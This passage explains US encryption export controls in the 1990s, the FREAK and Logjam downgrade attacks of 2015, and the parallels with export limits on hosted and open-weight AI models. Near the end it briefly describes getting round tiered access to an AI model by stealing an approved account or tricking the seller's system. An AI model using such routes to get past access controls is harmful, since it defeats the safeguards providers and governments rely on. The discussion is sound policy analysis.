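The government never expected the controls to stop the spread of strong encryption permanently, so the breaks and foreign products don't by themselves show that the controls failed. According to the Council, their main purposes were to delay that spread and to let the government watch and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read other people's messages would shrink in the long run.

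The export controls partly succeeded in delaying the use of strong encryption. A study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency in January 1996 found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so weakening their products weakened what most people used. Supporters of the controls also pointed out that much of the traffic intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted.

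But few Americans used encryption either, though they could buy it freely, so some of the delay must have come from lack of interest. The Council attributed the delay to both this and the export controls, and nobody knows how much sooner strong encryption would have spread without the controls. The controls did nothing to stop major powers, which made their own encryption.

The aim of delay also explains some decisions that critics mocked. The State Department let people export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of encryption programs, but not a disk with the same code. Typing in the code took extra work and could introduce mistakes. The Council similarly reasoned that two copies of PGP abroad were no threat to national security, but 20 million might be.

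In November 1996, President Clinton declared that exporting encryption could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available. His order also exempted questions about the availability of those products from public disclosure and court review. Disregarding foreign products makes sense if the government cared about the products that most people used. It also meant that a seller losing customers to a foreign rival couldn't cite the rival's product as grounds for a licence.

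### The weak version in 2015

Many websites still accepted export-grade keys after 2000, at first so that people with old browsers could connect and later because nobody had switched the option off. In March 2015, researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could ask the site for a 512-bit public key, and a bug in several major browsers made them accept that key even though they had requested a stronger one. In 1999, breaking a 512-bit key had taken 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer more than five months. By 2015, it took a few hours and about $100 of rented cloud computing.

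University of Michigan researchers scanned the web and found that about 37% of sites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including about a tenth of the million most popular sites. Two months later, another team disclosed Logjam, which used a weakness in the connection protocol itself and affected 8.4% of the top million sites. Most of the vulnerable sites relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computing on that number, an attacker could break into individual connections in about a minute.

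The people at risk in 2015 included Americans who had never been subject to the export limit. Browser makers could fix their own software, but each site owner had to remove the export-grade option separately.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Several writers have compared these controls with limits on AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls the parallel close because software costs almost nothing to copy and experts take their knowledge with them when they move abroad. *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, from ISACA, an association of security and audit professionals, compares the alarm over the newest models to the alarm over PGP and notes that the attempt to contain PGP failed.

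The argument from copying applies poorly to a model that stays on the seller's computers. Anyone abroad with one disk could make any number of copies of PGP, and the copies needed nothing further from Zimmermann. But Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone when the US government ordered it in June 2026 to cut off foreigners. In 1996 the Council wrote that governments could control encryption hardware much as they controlled other munitions, but not software. A hosted model is more like the hardware in this respect. Corgea's *The crypto wars are back this time over AI models*, a security vendor's blog post, mostly argues that history is repeating itself but concedes that limits on a hosted model are easier to enforce.

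Open-weight models are much closer to PGP, because anyone can download and keep them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that governments should therefore rely more on controlling AI hardware, which can't be copied like a file, while keeping safety tests and other safeguards for the models themselves. It also warns that restrictions alone can push users toward less transparent suppliers. The relay trade in China shows this happening with closed models too.

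An article on Lawfare, a national security law site, doubts that controlling hardware works any better. It argues that limits on chip exports to China may have sped up the progress of Chinese AI companies, whose open-weight models went from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Those figures are weak evidence of the models' ability, because the models are also much cheaper. They don't show how good the models would be if China had been able to buy more chips. The Council noted a similar pattern in earlier industries, where strong foreign rivals tended to appear around the time the United States tightened export controls, but said this did not prove that the controls were the cause.

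Limits on a hosted model are also easier to revise. The 40-bit limit was built into millions of copies of software, and changing it took years of negotiation. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology and cybersecurity filters within three months of launch by changing software on its own servers. But AI limits can become outdated when open-weight models catch up. If an attacker can download one that writes the same exploits as Mythos, keeping Mythos from ordinary customers no longer protects anyone from those exploits.

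FREAK suggests another risk in keeping a strict and a loose version of the same product. The attackers got websites to use weak encryption instead of breaking the strong kind. Someone attacking a tiered AI model could similarly steal an approved customer's account, or trick the seller's system into treating an ordinary account as approved. Anthropic could correct such a mistake on its own servers, without waiting for thousands of site owners to update theirs.

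Delay may also be more useful for AI than it was for cryptography. In the 1990s, delaying the spread of strong encryption helped intelligence agencies but left ordinary users with weak protection for longer. Delaying the general release of a model that finds software flaws can protect ordinary users too, if approved defenders use the time to repair widely used programs, as Mozilla did with Firefox.
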